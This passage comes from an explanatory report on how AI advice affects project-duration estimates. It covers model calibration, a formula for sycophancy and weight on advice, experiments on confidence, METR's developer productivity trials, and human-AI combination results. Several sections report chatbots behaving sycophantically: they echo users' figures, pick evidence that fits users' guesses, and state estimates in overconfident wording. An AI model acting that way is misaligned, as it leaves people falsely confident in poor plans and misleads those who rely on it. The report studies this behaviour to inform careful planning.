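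A range can be both too narrow and too pessimistic. For example, a chatbot might give a 90% chance that a migration will take 11 to 13 months, and it takes nine. Telling the chatbot to be less optimistic would make that forecast worse, while widening the range in both directions could correct it.

Past results can show how much wider the ranges need to be. Suppose the manager has 20 old forecasts, each with a 90% range, and only 12 of the ranges contained the outcome. She could widen all the ranges until 18 contain it, then widen new ranges by the same proportion. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* used a more formal version of this method, which brought most of its ranges close to the intended 95% coverage. The method works only if the new project resembles the old ones.

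### Newer models and training on outcomes

Most of these studies used models that are at least several releases old, and none of the tests of models' statements about their own success included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) provides less direct evidence. In that study, models handled simulated customer-service cases for a phone company and labeled each message with the stage the case had reached. Partway through a case, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 gave the right label no more than 12% of the time. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were right 74% to 100% of the time partway through, but only 48% to 64% of the time once the case was finished. When these three models labeled a finished case wrongly, they always named an earlier stage.

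The newest models therefore tracked unfinished work better, and their mistakes at the end were cautious. This does not show that they are less overconfident, because the older models also named an earlier stage in most of their mistakes, and identifying which stage a case has reached is different from predicting whether the work will succeed.

Training may narrow the gap more directly. Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on simulated household tasks (*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*). At each step the model stated its chance of completing the task, and it was rewarded more for a lower Brier score. Its average calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without harming its success rate. The trained model could identify from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it still had difficulty telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

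## How AI advice changes a person's estimate and confidence

When the payroll manager consults a chatbot, her final estimate depends on what the chatbot would have estimated on its own, how much her own figure influenced its answer, and how far she moves towards that answer. The conversation may also change how confident she is in her plan.

### A model of advice

Suppose the manager expects the testing stage to take 70 days, and it will actually take 100. Call her estimate h, and call a the estimate that the chatbot would give without seeing hers. If it has seen hers, its answer moves a share s of the way from a towards h, because of anchoring, sycophancy or both. She then moves a share w of the way from her own estimate to that answer. This share w is her weight on advice. The result is:

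final estimate = h + w(1 − s)(a − h)

The table shows four cases in which she moves halfway (w = 0.5).

| Chatbot's own estimate (a) | Pull towards hers (s) | Answer she sees | Her final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 days | 0 | 110 days | 90 days |
| 110 days | 0.8 | 78 days | 74 days |
| 60 days | 0 | 60 days | 65 days |
| 60 days | 0.8 | 68 days | 69 days |

When the chatbot's own estimate is realistic, shifting its answer towards hers weakens the correction, as anchoring does, and she gets 4 days closer to the truth instead of 20. When the chatbot's own estimate is even shorter than hers, her optimism grows, but a sycophantic chatbot does less harm than an independent one. A chatbot could also amplify her optimism by going further than she did, for example by telling her that 70 days is cautious, which would make s greater than 1 in the formula.

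The formula has no term for confidence, but an AI estimate that echoes the manager's could also raise the manager's confidence. With s at 0.8, the manager sees two estimates that differ by only 8 days instead of 40.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists were measuring w long before chatbots existed. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon et al., 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants, who made a numerical estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. The average w was 0.32 when the description of the adviser suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. Moving halfway is a sensible default when two estimates are independent and about equally good, so people generally give advice too little weight. With neutral advisers, they gave more weight to advice on uncertain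 matters, such as share prices, than on questions with a factual answer. Advice may therefore move estimates of project duration more than it moves most other estimates.

People seem to treat advice from AI much the same way. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 participants forecast figures such as the number of applications to a city grant program. Participants gave an average weight of 0.38 to advice labeled as coming from the city's own AI system, 0.41 to advice from a personal AI assistant and 0.44 to advice from a human expert. The sample is too small to show that these weights differ. The researchers had fixed the advice beforehand, so s was zero and the experiment could measure only w.

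A second calculation, which gives more weight to rounds where the advice was far from the first estimate, produced weights between 0.55 and 0.65. Participants may therefore have moved a larger share of the way toward the advice when it was further from their first estimate. If planners do the same, a sycophantic answer will change their estimates less, both because it is closer to their first estimate and because they will move a smaller share of the way toward it.

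When participants saw advice from both AI systems, their own first estimate had a weight of only about 0.35 in their final one. A manager who consults two chatbots might therefore let them determine about two thirds of her final figure. That would be reasonable if the chatbots' advice were independent, but the three models that gave daily stock recommendations were almost always right or wrong together.

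Time pressure may lead people to give more weight to an AI's estimate. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology estimates, found that people gave their own estimate a weight of 0.57 and the AI's a weight of 0.41 when they had no time pressure. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48.

An average weight can also hide very different behavior, an objection that *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* attributes to Soll and Larrick. If half of a company's managers ignore a chatbot and half adopt its answer, the average weight is 0.5. Using the numbers in the first row of the table, their final estimates would be either 70 or 110 days, and nobody would hold the average estimate of 90. Some people never ask for advice at all. When Liu and Sinchaisri's participants had to type a short code to see the personal assistant's advice, 20 of the 69 never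 obtained it in ten rounds.

People still give advice too little weight when they have evidence that the adviser is good. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* reports that people adjusted to the adviser's accuracy but gave their own judgment too much weight with every type of adviser, even in an experiment where they received information about both their own performance and the adviser's.

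### When agreement is reasonable

The manager knows her staff, so her figure may be evidence that a good adviser should take into account. *BASIL* (2025) separates such updating from sycophancy by asking a model the same question in three ways: with no opinion attached, with an opinion from a third party, and with the same opinion from the user. The manager could ask for an estimate in three separate chats, first with no figure, then with "a colleague expects 70 days", and finally with "I expect 70 days". A change between the first two answers shows the effect of the figure itself, and any further change in the third shows the effect of the figure being hers. Some of that last change may still be reasonable if she knows more than the colleague.

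A few tests of this kind could miss an occasional problem. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes how often a model shifts its answers towards the user's view from how far it shifts them on average. A chatbot that shifts its estimate by 32 days in one chat out of ten has the same average shift as one that shifts it by 3.2 days in every chat. The manager would probably notice nothing in three tests of the first chatbot, but she could lose most of the correction in a chat where the 32-day shift occurs.

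### Executives and Nvidia's share price

In at least one experiment, people who consulted a chatbot became more optimistic. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) showed about 300 managers and executives a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and asked each to privately forecast the price one month later (*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, *Harvard Business Review*). They then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues, and everyone forecast again.

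*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that people who used ChatGPT raised their stock price forecasts by an average of $5.11, while people in a discussion group lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts were less accurate than its first ones, while the discussion group's were more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to forecast a price with decimals, which the researchers interpreted as overconfidence. People in the discussion group became less likely to do so.

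A more likely explanation for this pattern than sycophancy alone is that ChatGPT's answers were more optimistic than the executives' first forecasts, as in the third row of the table. A chatbot that merely echoed each executive would have left the forecasts unchanged. If the executives gave ChatGPT's answers a weight of 0.4, those answers were about $13 above their first forecasts on average. Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT extrapolated Nvidia's steep rise, which would fit the trend-following that Chen and colleagues measured in GPT-4o. They also suggest that executives deferred to its detailed, confident answers, and that people in a group hold back for fear of looking naive. The experiment did not vary these factors separately, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

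The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the evidence on optimism. Everyone forecast the same stock for the same month, so the forecasts were tested against only one outcome. The price evidently came in below most forecasts, so any influence that raised them would have increased the error. If Nvidia had surged instead, the same $5.11 change might have looked like the result of good advice. The sample of 300 participants gives a clearer picture of how executives respond to ChatGPT, but not of how well ChatGPT forecasts.

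The study also had no group that reconsidered its estimates alone, so the $7.31 difference between the two groups' changes compares ChatGPT with discussion, not with no advice. ChatGPT had no live market data. Decimals are also a doubtful sign of confidence, because someone who starts at $140, reads $145.50 and takes the midpoint can write $142.75 without feeling any surer.

### Thirty decisions with a sycophantic chatbot

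In a larger experiment, sycophantic advice moderated people's decisions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 US adults ten tasks each from a set of 30. The tasks included working out a tax bill, dividing money between savings and shares, and deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants indicated which way they were leaning, then made some decisions without advice and others after chatting for about three minutes with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. The suggested opening message to the chatbot included the participant's leaning.

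Of the considerations the chatbot raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning. Yet decisions by people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. Those who leaned towards a higher number lowered their choices by 0.11 standard deviations, and those who leaned towards a lower one raised theirs by 0.10. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that the chats would push people further apart.

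The advice formula helps to interpret the size of this effect. If two people start with different estimates and the chatbot's independent estimate would be the same for both, the gap between them shrinks to:

new gap = [1 − w(1 − s)] × old gap

Without a chat, the two groups' decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chat closed about 21% of that gap, which implies that w(1 − s) was about 0.21. In a third version, Conlon and Schwardmann instructed the chatbot to help participants feel confident in their leaning. The supporting share rose to 77%, and the chat closed only about 3% of the gap, which could be due to chance. If w was 0.4 in both versions, s was about 0.5 for the ordinary chatbot and 0.9 for the more sycophantic one. These values are rough because participants began with a direction rather than a number, and the chatbot often gave arguments instead of an estimate. But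 they show how clearly sycophantic advice can still moderate people's views.

AI advice can bring people's estimates closer together without making them less optimistic. If two planners expect a 100-day job to take 60 and 80 days, and a chatbot moves them to 65 and 75, the gap between them halves but their average is still 70. Planners tend to err in the same direction, so a change in their average matters more than a change in the gap.

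The accuracy results are therefore more relevant. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Most of those answers could be calculated from the task description, including the tax bill and even a forecast of a company's earnings. The testing stage of a payroll project can't be estimated with such a formula, so the chatbot might help less there. Participants who had used a chatbot were also more confident in their decisions, whether or not the task had a correct answer. Greater accuracy may justify some of the extra confidence on tasks with a correct answer, but we can't check whether it is justified on the others.

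Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot helped by supplying information. Decisions converged more when it stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing considerations. The balance of arguments predicted the outcome better than flattery did. They also suggest that experienced users expect slanted advice and correct for it, which fits their finding that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others.

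The formula shows what such a correction requires. A manager who starts at 70 days, reads 78 and knows that s is 0.8 can recover the chatbot's own estimate:

a = (answer − s × h) ÷ (1 − s) = (78 − 56) ÷ 0.2 = 110 days

If she believes that s is only 0.5, the same calculation gives 86 days, and she is still too optimistic. Even if she uses the right value, a random one-day change in the answer shifts her result by five days. Asking without mentioning her figure is much easier.

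Newer chatbots appear to be about as sycophantic as the ones in the experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. All of them raised more supporting than opposing considerations, and the slant has shown no clear trend since 2024. The researchers did not test how these models affect people's decisions.

### Confidence without progress

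A chatbot can mislead people without saying anything false if it chooses evidence that fits what they already believe. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this would happen even to someone who reasons perfectly from the evidence but doesn't know how the chatbot chose it.

A person trying to guess the rule behind a set of number triples might think "even numbers rising by two" and "any even numbers" equally likely. Fewer triples fit the first rule, so a triple such as 8-10-12 might be ten times as likely under it as under the second. If the triples are random examples of the true rule, one such triple makes the odds 10 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule, and two make them 100 to 1. But if a chatbot picks triples to match the person's guess, they would appear whichever rule was true, so the odds should stay even. A person who mistakes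 two such triples for random examples becomes 99% sure of the narrow rule without any evidence for it. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such people, beliefs are the same after the conversation as before, although each person grows surer of their initial guess.

In one experiment, 557 people tried to guess a rule about sets of three numbers with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. Everyone started with the triple 2-4-6, and the true rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated their guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. Between rounds, the chatbot gave them another triple.

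| How the chatbot chose triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot's results were close to those of the chatbot designed to confirm people's guesses. People who used the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident, although about 94% of them had the wrong rule. Most of the difference between them and the people who saw random triples comes from the second group's loss of confidence. That loss was largely appropriate, because 70% of that group were also still wrong. The groups are not perfectly comparable, since 16% of the people who saw random triples gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the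 chatbot confirmed.

A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule, no worse than with the ordinary chatbot. This suggests, as Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did, that the choice of evidence matters more than the compliments.

A manager might similarly ask an AI assistant for examples of companies that replaced their payroll system in six months. Every example could be true, but the list would still not show how many companies took longer. If the manager treats the examples as a random sample, they will become more confident in a six-month estimate without good reason.

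Sycophantic chatbots can also make people more certain that they are right in a personal conflict. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves as more in the right than those who used a non-sycophantic one. Because every participant used a chatbot, the comparison does not show whether an ordinary chatbot makes people more certain than they would be without advice.

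### Confident wording

The wording of an answer also affects whether people rely on it. In a study by Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, bilingual participants were given hard geography questions and saw only the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's". They then chose whether to rely on the hidden answer or look it up. Averaged over four languages, they relied on about 65% of the replies that began with strong expressions of certainty. They relied less on hedged replies. Earlier work by Zhou and colleagues found that people rely even more on plain replies, such as "The answer is", than on those that express certainty. A bare "Testing will take 78 days" may therefore seem at least as certain as the same estimate preceded by "I am sure".

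Strong wording was a poor guide to accuracy. On a separate set of exam questions, GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when its wording was strong, and two Llama models showed no clear difference. In English, 11.3% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, and participants relied on 66.3% of such replies. Rathi and colleagues multiply these figures to estimate that people would rely on a wrong answer for about 7.5% of strongly worded replies. This assumes that people are as likely to rely on a wrong answer as on a right one. That was true in the game because participants could not see the answers, but a planner can see an estimate and reject it if it is absurd.

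More hedging may not help much. The models hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but participants were more likely to rely on hedged replies in Japanese. A manager whose chatbot qualifies every estimate could similarly stop noticing the qualifications.

Post-training is a likely source of the confident style. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) traces it there and reports that the people who graded answers were biased against expressions of uncertainty.

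### Which results apply to project plans

The experiments on Nvidia, the 30 decisions and the number game conflict less than they seem to, because the chatbots differed in how much useful information they gave. A chatbot could calculate a tax bill, which many participants found difficult, but it could not calculate Nvidia's price a month later. In the number game, the ordinary chatbot could easily have supplied an informative triple but seldom did.

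A project plan contains all three kinds of problem. If the manager asks what usually delays a payroll migration, the chatbot can tell her about errors in old records or late changes to tax rules, and she may benefit, as people did on the 30 decisions. If she asks how fast her own staff will work, the chatbot has little information about them, and its answer could move her estimate in either direction, as ChatGPT moved the executives' estimates. If she asks it to support her plan, it is likely to give her selective evidence, as in the number game.

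Entrepreneurs often seem to ask AI to support their plans. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship*, a review of 112 articles by Lu, Zhao and Zheng (2026), describes a study by D'Angelo and colleagues in which founders' assumptions shaped what they asked a chatbot, and its answers then reinforced those assumptions. A founder who asks "Why will my sleep app for college students succeed?" will mostly get reasons for success. Leaving estimates out of the prompt would not prevent this, since the question already contains none. Lu and colleagues also warn that tables, references and a confident tone can make such answers look more objective than they are. Much of their evidence on overconfidence comes from people who were not entrepreneurs.

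In all three experiments, people became more confident, or at least more precise, after consulting an ordinary chatbot, but they became more accurate in only one. Feeling reassured after a chat is therefore poor evidence that the manager's estimate has improved. The effect could be stronger for her than for the participants, who chatted for minutes and were not estimating the length of their own projects. She may return to the same conversation for weeks, with her plan and the chatbot's earlier agreement already in the prompt.

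A planner can measure how a chatbot affects her estimates if she writes down her own figure before she asks. For example, she might start at 70 days, get 110 from a fresh chat without her figure and 78 from a chat with it, and settle on 74. Sharing her figure closed 32 days of the 40-day gap between her estimate and the chatbot's, so s is 32 ÷ 40, or 0.8. She then moved 4 of the 8 days towards the chatbot's second answer, so w is 4 ÷ 8, or 0.5. Trusting that answer more would add at most another 4 days to her estimate, while using the fresh chat's answer at the same weight would add 16.

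## How much time people expect AI to save

AI can make a schedule more optimistic even if nobody asks a chatbot how long the project will take. A payroll manager who knows her staff will use AI tools may assume the work will go faster and shorten the plan. Several studies have compared such expectations with measured times, but mostly for software tasks of a few hours or exercises of a minute or two, not for whole projects.

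### A trial with experienced developers

The best-known comparison comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The study's 16 developers had worked on large open-source software projects for an average of five years. They chose 246 real tasks from those projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

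| Source of the figure | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On these averages, the developers expected a task that takes 100 minutes without AI to take 76 minutes with it, but it actually took 119. Although they misjudged the effect of AI, they were still good at telling long tasks from short ones, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times both with and without AI.

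The slowdown result is dated, since it concerns tools from the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues also warn against generalizing it, because the developers knew their code unusually well and the projects were large and complex. The forecasting error matters more for planners. After many hours of work with the tools, the developers still believed that AI had saved them about a fifth of their time, when it had slowed them down by about that much. Becker and colleagues think this optimism probably contributed to the slowdown, because people who expect AI to help may keep using it on tasks where it doesn't.

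### Results with newer tools

In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced completion times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first study, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimate is a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both estimates now point to a speedup, but both intervals include no change.

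METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because they leave out some developers and tasks. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR therefore thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates. This is plausible, but it assumes developers can tell which tasks AI speeds up most, and in the first trial they were wrong about the average effect.

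The update reports how long the work took but not how long the developers had expected it to take, so it is evidence that the tools have improved but doesn't show whether people's forecasts have become more accurate.

### The speedup illusion

Two preregistered studies tested the same kind of forecast on much shorter tasks. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026), Yu, Cheng and colleagues used 24 tasks, such as finding a spelling error or summarizing an article. Some of their 1,237 participants predicted how long the tasks would take and others did them, either alone or with GPT-4o.

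People's predictions for working alone missed the average time by less than three seconds, but the tasks took 58 seconds longer than predicted with AI. AI saved 26 seconds on the harder versions of the tasks but made no significant difference on the easy ones or overall. People predicted that AI would save them about 69 seconds per task, but that a highly intelligent person would save them only 17.

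Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found much the same in a larger project with 2,691 participants across three studies. The second of these gives the clearest comparison:

| | Alone | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 s | 43.3 s | 55.7 s |
| Measured | 93.7 s | 86.2 s | 7.5 s |

People expected AI to cut the time by 56%. It cut the time by 8%, a reduction small enough that it could be due to chance. On the easy tasks, AI added ten seconds. Participants spent an average of 49 seconds writing prompts and 38 seconds reading and using the answers, which is a long time for a sum like 27 + 56. Everyone in the AI group had to use the chatbot at least once per task, so their times were probably worse than those of someone who used it only when it seemed worthwhile. The two projects share most of their researchers and many of their tasks,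 so the second is not a fully independent confirmation of the first.

The size of this error is weak evidence about the payroll project, because a minute of typing can cancel the benefit of AI on a one-minute task but hardly matters on a week's work. The source of the error is more relevant to the project. Participants did not commit the planning fallacy when they predicted their own unaided work, so nearly all of their optimism about time came from what they believed about AI. Yu and colleagues suggest that people mistake less effort for less time. In the smaller study, participants rated the tasks 0.6 points less demanding with AI on a seven-point scale, even though the tasks took about as long. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, staff who find their work easier with AI may sincerely report a speedup that has not happened.

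### Overrating the finished work

A schedule also needs time for corrections, and people who overrate AI-assisted work will probably leave too little. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people attempted 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT. They solved 13.0 on average but believed they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study, people who worked on the same problems without help solved 9.5.

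Part of this overconfidence has little to do with AI. The participants thought they would have solved 11.6 problems alone, about two more than the unaided group solved. They therefore believed ChatGPT had added 4.9 problems to their score, while the comparison with the unaided group suggests it added about 3.5. By this estimate, they overestimated the benefit of AI by less than they overestimated their performance, although the comparison is between different groups of people.

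*Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a second experiment, with 452 people, in which participants again rated their performance too highly. They did so even though the researchers had promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment, according to *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an article from the Finnish computing institute HIIT. Most participants sent only one prompt per problem, often just a copy of the question, and accepted the answer. People who knew more about AI were more overconfident, so a manager should not assume that her most enthusiastic AI user will give the most realistic estimate.

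### Whether better models close the gap

As AI models improve, a given forecast of time savings becomes easier to meet, but people may also forecast larger savings. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. That would be a time saving of about 67%, compared with the 24% that developers forecast a year earlier. One participant in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reported completing a year's project in two months.

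The survey includes a reason not to put the threefold figure into a schedule. When METR asked about the value of the work instead of its speed, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. People may use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building an interactive dashboard the project doesn't really need, and doing those quickly doesn't bring the project's end date closer. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

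Measured gains at companies are mostly smaller than people expect. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) estimates that engineers at Microsoft who adopted coding agents completed about 24% more code changes than they otherwise would have. The engineers chose whether to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows another software company, whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of completed code changes per engineer within twelve months. The company reached this ambitious target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by only about 12% on first using AI, and most of the remaining gain that He and colleagues could link to individual AI use came as developers used it more. A plan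 that assumed output would double from the first week would therefore have failed.

Although output rose, changes written with AI took about 22% longer from first draft to completion than comparable ones, and reviewers had about twice as many changes to check. The gain in output was 44% in newer parts of the code but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in parts begun before 2022. The manager's payroll migration involves old records and old software, so it may be more like the work on older code.

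People can also underestimate how much time AI saves. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes an early trial in which programmers built a simple web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, but guessed that they had gained only about 35%. The true gain could have been anywhere from 21% to 89%, so their guess may have been right. The task was also small and self-contained, the kind on which people seem most likely to underestimate AI. Lobentanzer also reports that 86.5% of 252 doctors in a hospital setting believed an AI note-taking tool had reduced their paperwork time, but those who perceived a saving were no more likely than the others to have had one.

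### What experience teaches

Experience with AI seems to improve people's results more reliably than their judgment of them. Someone who finishes a task with AI doesn't find out how long it would have taken without it, so ordinary work provides little of the feedback that keeps weather forecasters accurate. In the study of 1,237 people, more frequent AI users overestimated the time savings just as much as less frequent users. The law-test participants expected to solve 16.0 problems before they started. Their estimate afterwards was half a problem higher and even less accurate.

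In the third study in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, the researchers randomly assigned people to do two short tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose whether to use AI for two more easy ones. Those who had started with AI chose it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone, and were less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues conclude that using AI made the misjudgment worse. But the people who had worked alone had just seen how quickly they could do such tasks, which may explain some of the difference.

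Knowing the research may help people estimate AI's time savings more than using the tools does. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey, and METR leans towards the explanation that they had its earlier findings in mind. The staff may also have overcorrected, or their work may benefit less from AI.

### A schedule cut in advance

Suppose the manager planned six months for the payroll migration before her company bought AI tools, and that it would really have taken nine. She now assumes that AI will save a third of the time and cuts the plan to four months. But AI speeds up only some of the work, such as writing conversion scripts. It doesn't shorten the wait for the month-end payroll runs that her staff need for testing, or for the auditors' approval. The actual duration is:

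duration with AI = duration without AI × (1 − share of the work affected × share of time saved on it)

If AI affects half of the work, the result depends on how much time it saves there.

| Effect of AI on that half | Actual duration | Overrun on the four-month plan |
|---|---|---|
| 19% more time, as in METR's first trial | 9.9 months | 5.9 months |
| No change | 9 months | 5 months |
| A third less time, as she assumed | 7.5 months | 3.5 months |
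| Two thirds less time (three times as fast) | 6 months | 2 months |

In the third row, she correctly estimates how much time AI saves on the tasks it affects, and the project finishes six weeks sooner than it would have without AI. Yet it overruns by three and a half months instead of three, because she applied the saving to the whole schedule and started from an estimate that was already too short. Even a threefold speedup on those tasks would only bring the project back to her original six months. She would have cut her estimate too little only if AI saved much more time, for example 60% on all of the work, which would finish the project in 3.6 months.

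She would do better to correct the six-month estimate first, using records of past projects, and then subtract a saving only from the tasks that AI affects. If a chatbot supplied the estimate, she should check whether it already assumed that her staff would use AI, or she may count the same saving twice. She should treat an agent's forecast of its own running time separately, because those forecasts tend to be too long.

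Her own staff can measure how much time AI saves. They could list 20 similar tasks, toss a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and record the hours until someone has checked and accepted the result. The list should include tasks they would hate to do without AI, because leaving those out would hide the largest savings, as it probably did in METR's second experiment. Twenty tasks would give only a rough figure, but it would be specific to her staff and software.

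## Whether people and AI together estimate better than either alone

A manager who has both her own estimate and a chatbot's can average the two, or revise hers after reading the chatbot's. The result could be better than her own estimate but worse than the chatbot's, so researchers distinguish augmentation, where people with AI do better than people alone, from synergy, where they do better than either people or AI alone.

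### The arithmetic of averaging

Averaging helps because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the manager and the chatbot have both estimated many projects, and neither is too high or too low on average. The manager's errors have a spread (standard deviation) of 30 days and the chatbot's a spread of 15. The correlation between their errors is 0.2, so they tend only slightly to be wrong in the same direction. If k is the weight on her estimate and 1 − k the weight on the chatbot's, the spread of the combined errors is given by:

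spread² = k² × 30² + (1 − k)² × 15² + 2k(1 − k) × 0.2 × 30 × 15

| Combination | Weight on her estimate (k) | Spread of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Her estimate alone | 100% | 30 days |
| Her estimate, revised with a weight on advice of 0.4 | 60% | 20.1 days |
| Plain average | 50% | 18.1 days |
| Best possible weights | 14% | 14.3 days |
| The chatbot's estimate alone | 0% | 15 days |

Every combination in the table beats the manager's own estimate, but only the one that gives her estimate almost no weight beats the chatbot's, and by less than a day. A weight on advice of 0.4 is typical of the experiments described earlier. People who give a much better adviser that weight should therefore achieve augmentation but not synergy.

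The plain average does better when the manager and the chatbot are closer in accuracy. It would be more accurate than the chatbot alone if the manager's spread were below about 23 days, and if both spreads were 15 days, its spread would be 11.6. Averaging helps less when their errors are more correlated. With two spreads of 15 days and a correlation of 0.8, it would reduce the spread only to 14.2. With the original spreads of 30 and 15, the best weight on the manager's estimate would fall to zero at a correlation of 0.5, so her estimate would add nothing.

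If the chatbot sees her figure, her estimate counts twice in the average, as in the earlier example of the six-month deadline. If the chatbot's answer moves halfway towards hers, the spread of the plain average rises from 18.1 days to 23.5.

### A bias that both share

The errors discussed so far average out to zero. But if the manager and the chatbot are both too optimistic by 20 days, any weighted average of their estimates is also 20 days too short.

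The root-mean-square error includes both bias and spread. In this example, with a shared bias of 20 days, it is 25.0 days for the chatbot alone, 24.6 for the best combination and 26.9 for the plain average. Removing the bias from the chatbot's estimates would reduce their error by 10 days, to 15, whereas combining them with the manager's reduces it by less than half a day at best.

Averaging a person's estimates with an AI's reduces bias when the two err in opposite directions. If a manager's estimates are typically 30 days too short and a chatbot's are 10 days too long, their average is only 10 days too short. Language models overestimate some kinds of work and underestimate others, so the manager can only tell whether the chatbot's errors offset hers by comparing past estimates with results.

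### Experiments on people with AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Its effect size, Hedges' g, is roughly the difference between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23). This is augmentation but not synergy, as in the table.

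The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). One study shows both patterns with the same design. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

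Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the AI. People in the bird study evidently followed the AI on some pictures and overruled it on others, so simple averaging would not explain the result. A manager would likewise need to be able to tell which parts of a chatbot's schedule are realistic. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

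These results apply only loosely to project estimates. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they predate the current chatbots. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed list of options. In these tasks, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). In tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better on average (g = 0.19), but the difference could be due to chance. Drafting a project plan is a creation task, while deciding whether six months is realistic is closer to a decision. A chatbot could therefore help the manager write a fuller plan without helping her judge its deadline.

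Synergy is also a strict standard, because researchers learn whether the person or the AI was better only after scoring the answers. The manager has to decide before her project starts. If she doesn't know whether to trust herself or the chatbot, a combination that does better than the worse of the two may still be her best choice.

### Learning when to trust the AI

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the right answers as they went along. In a typical experiment, people did about 30 tasks in a single session, without practice or feedback.

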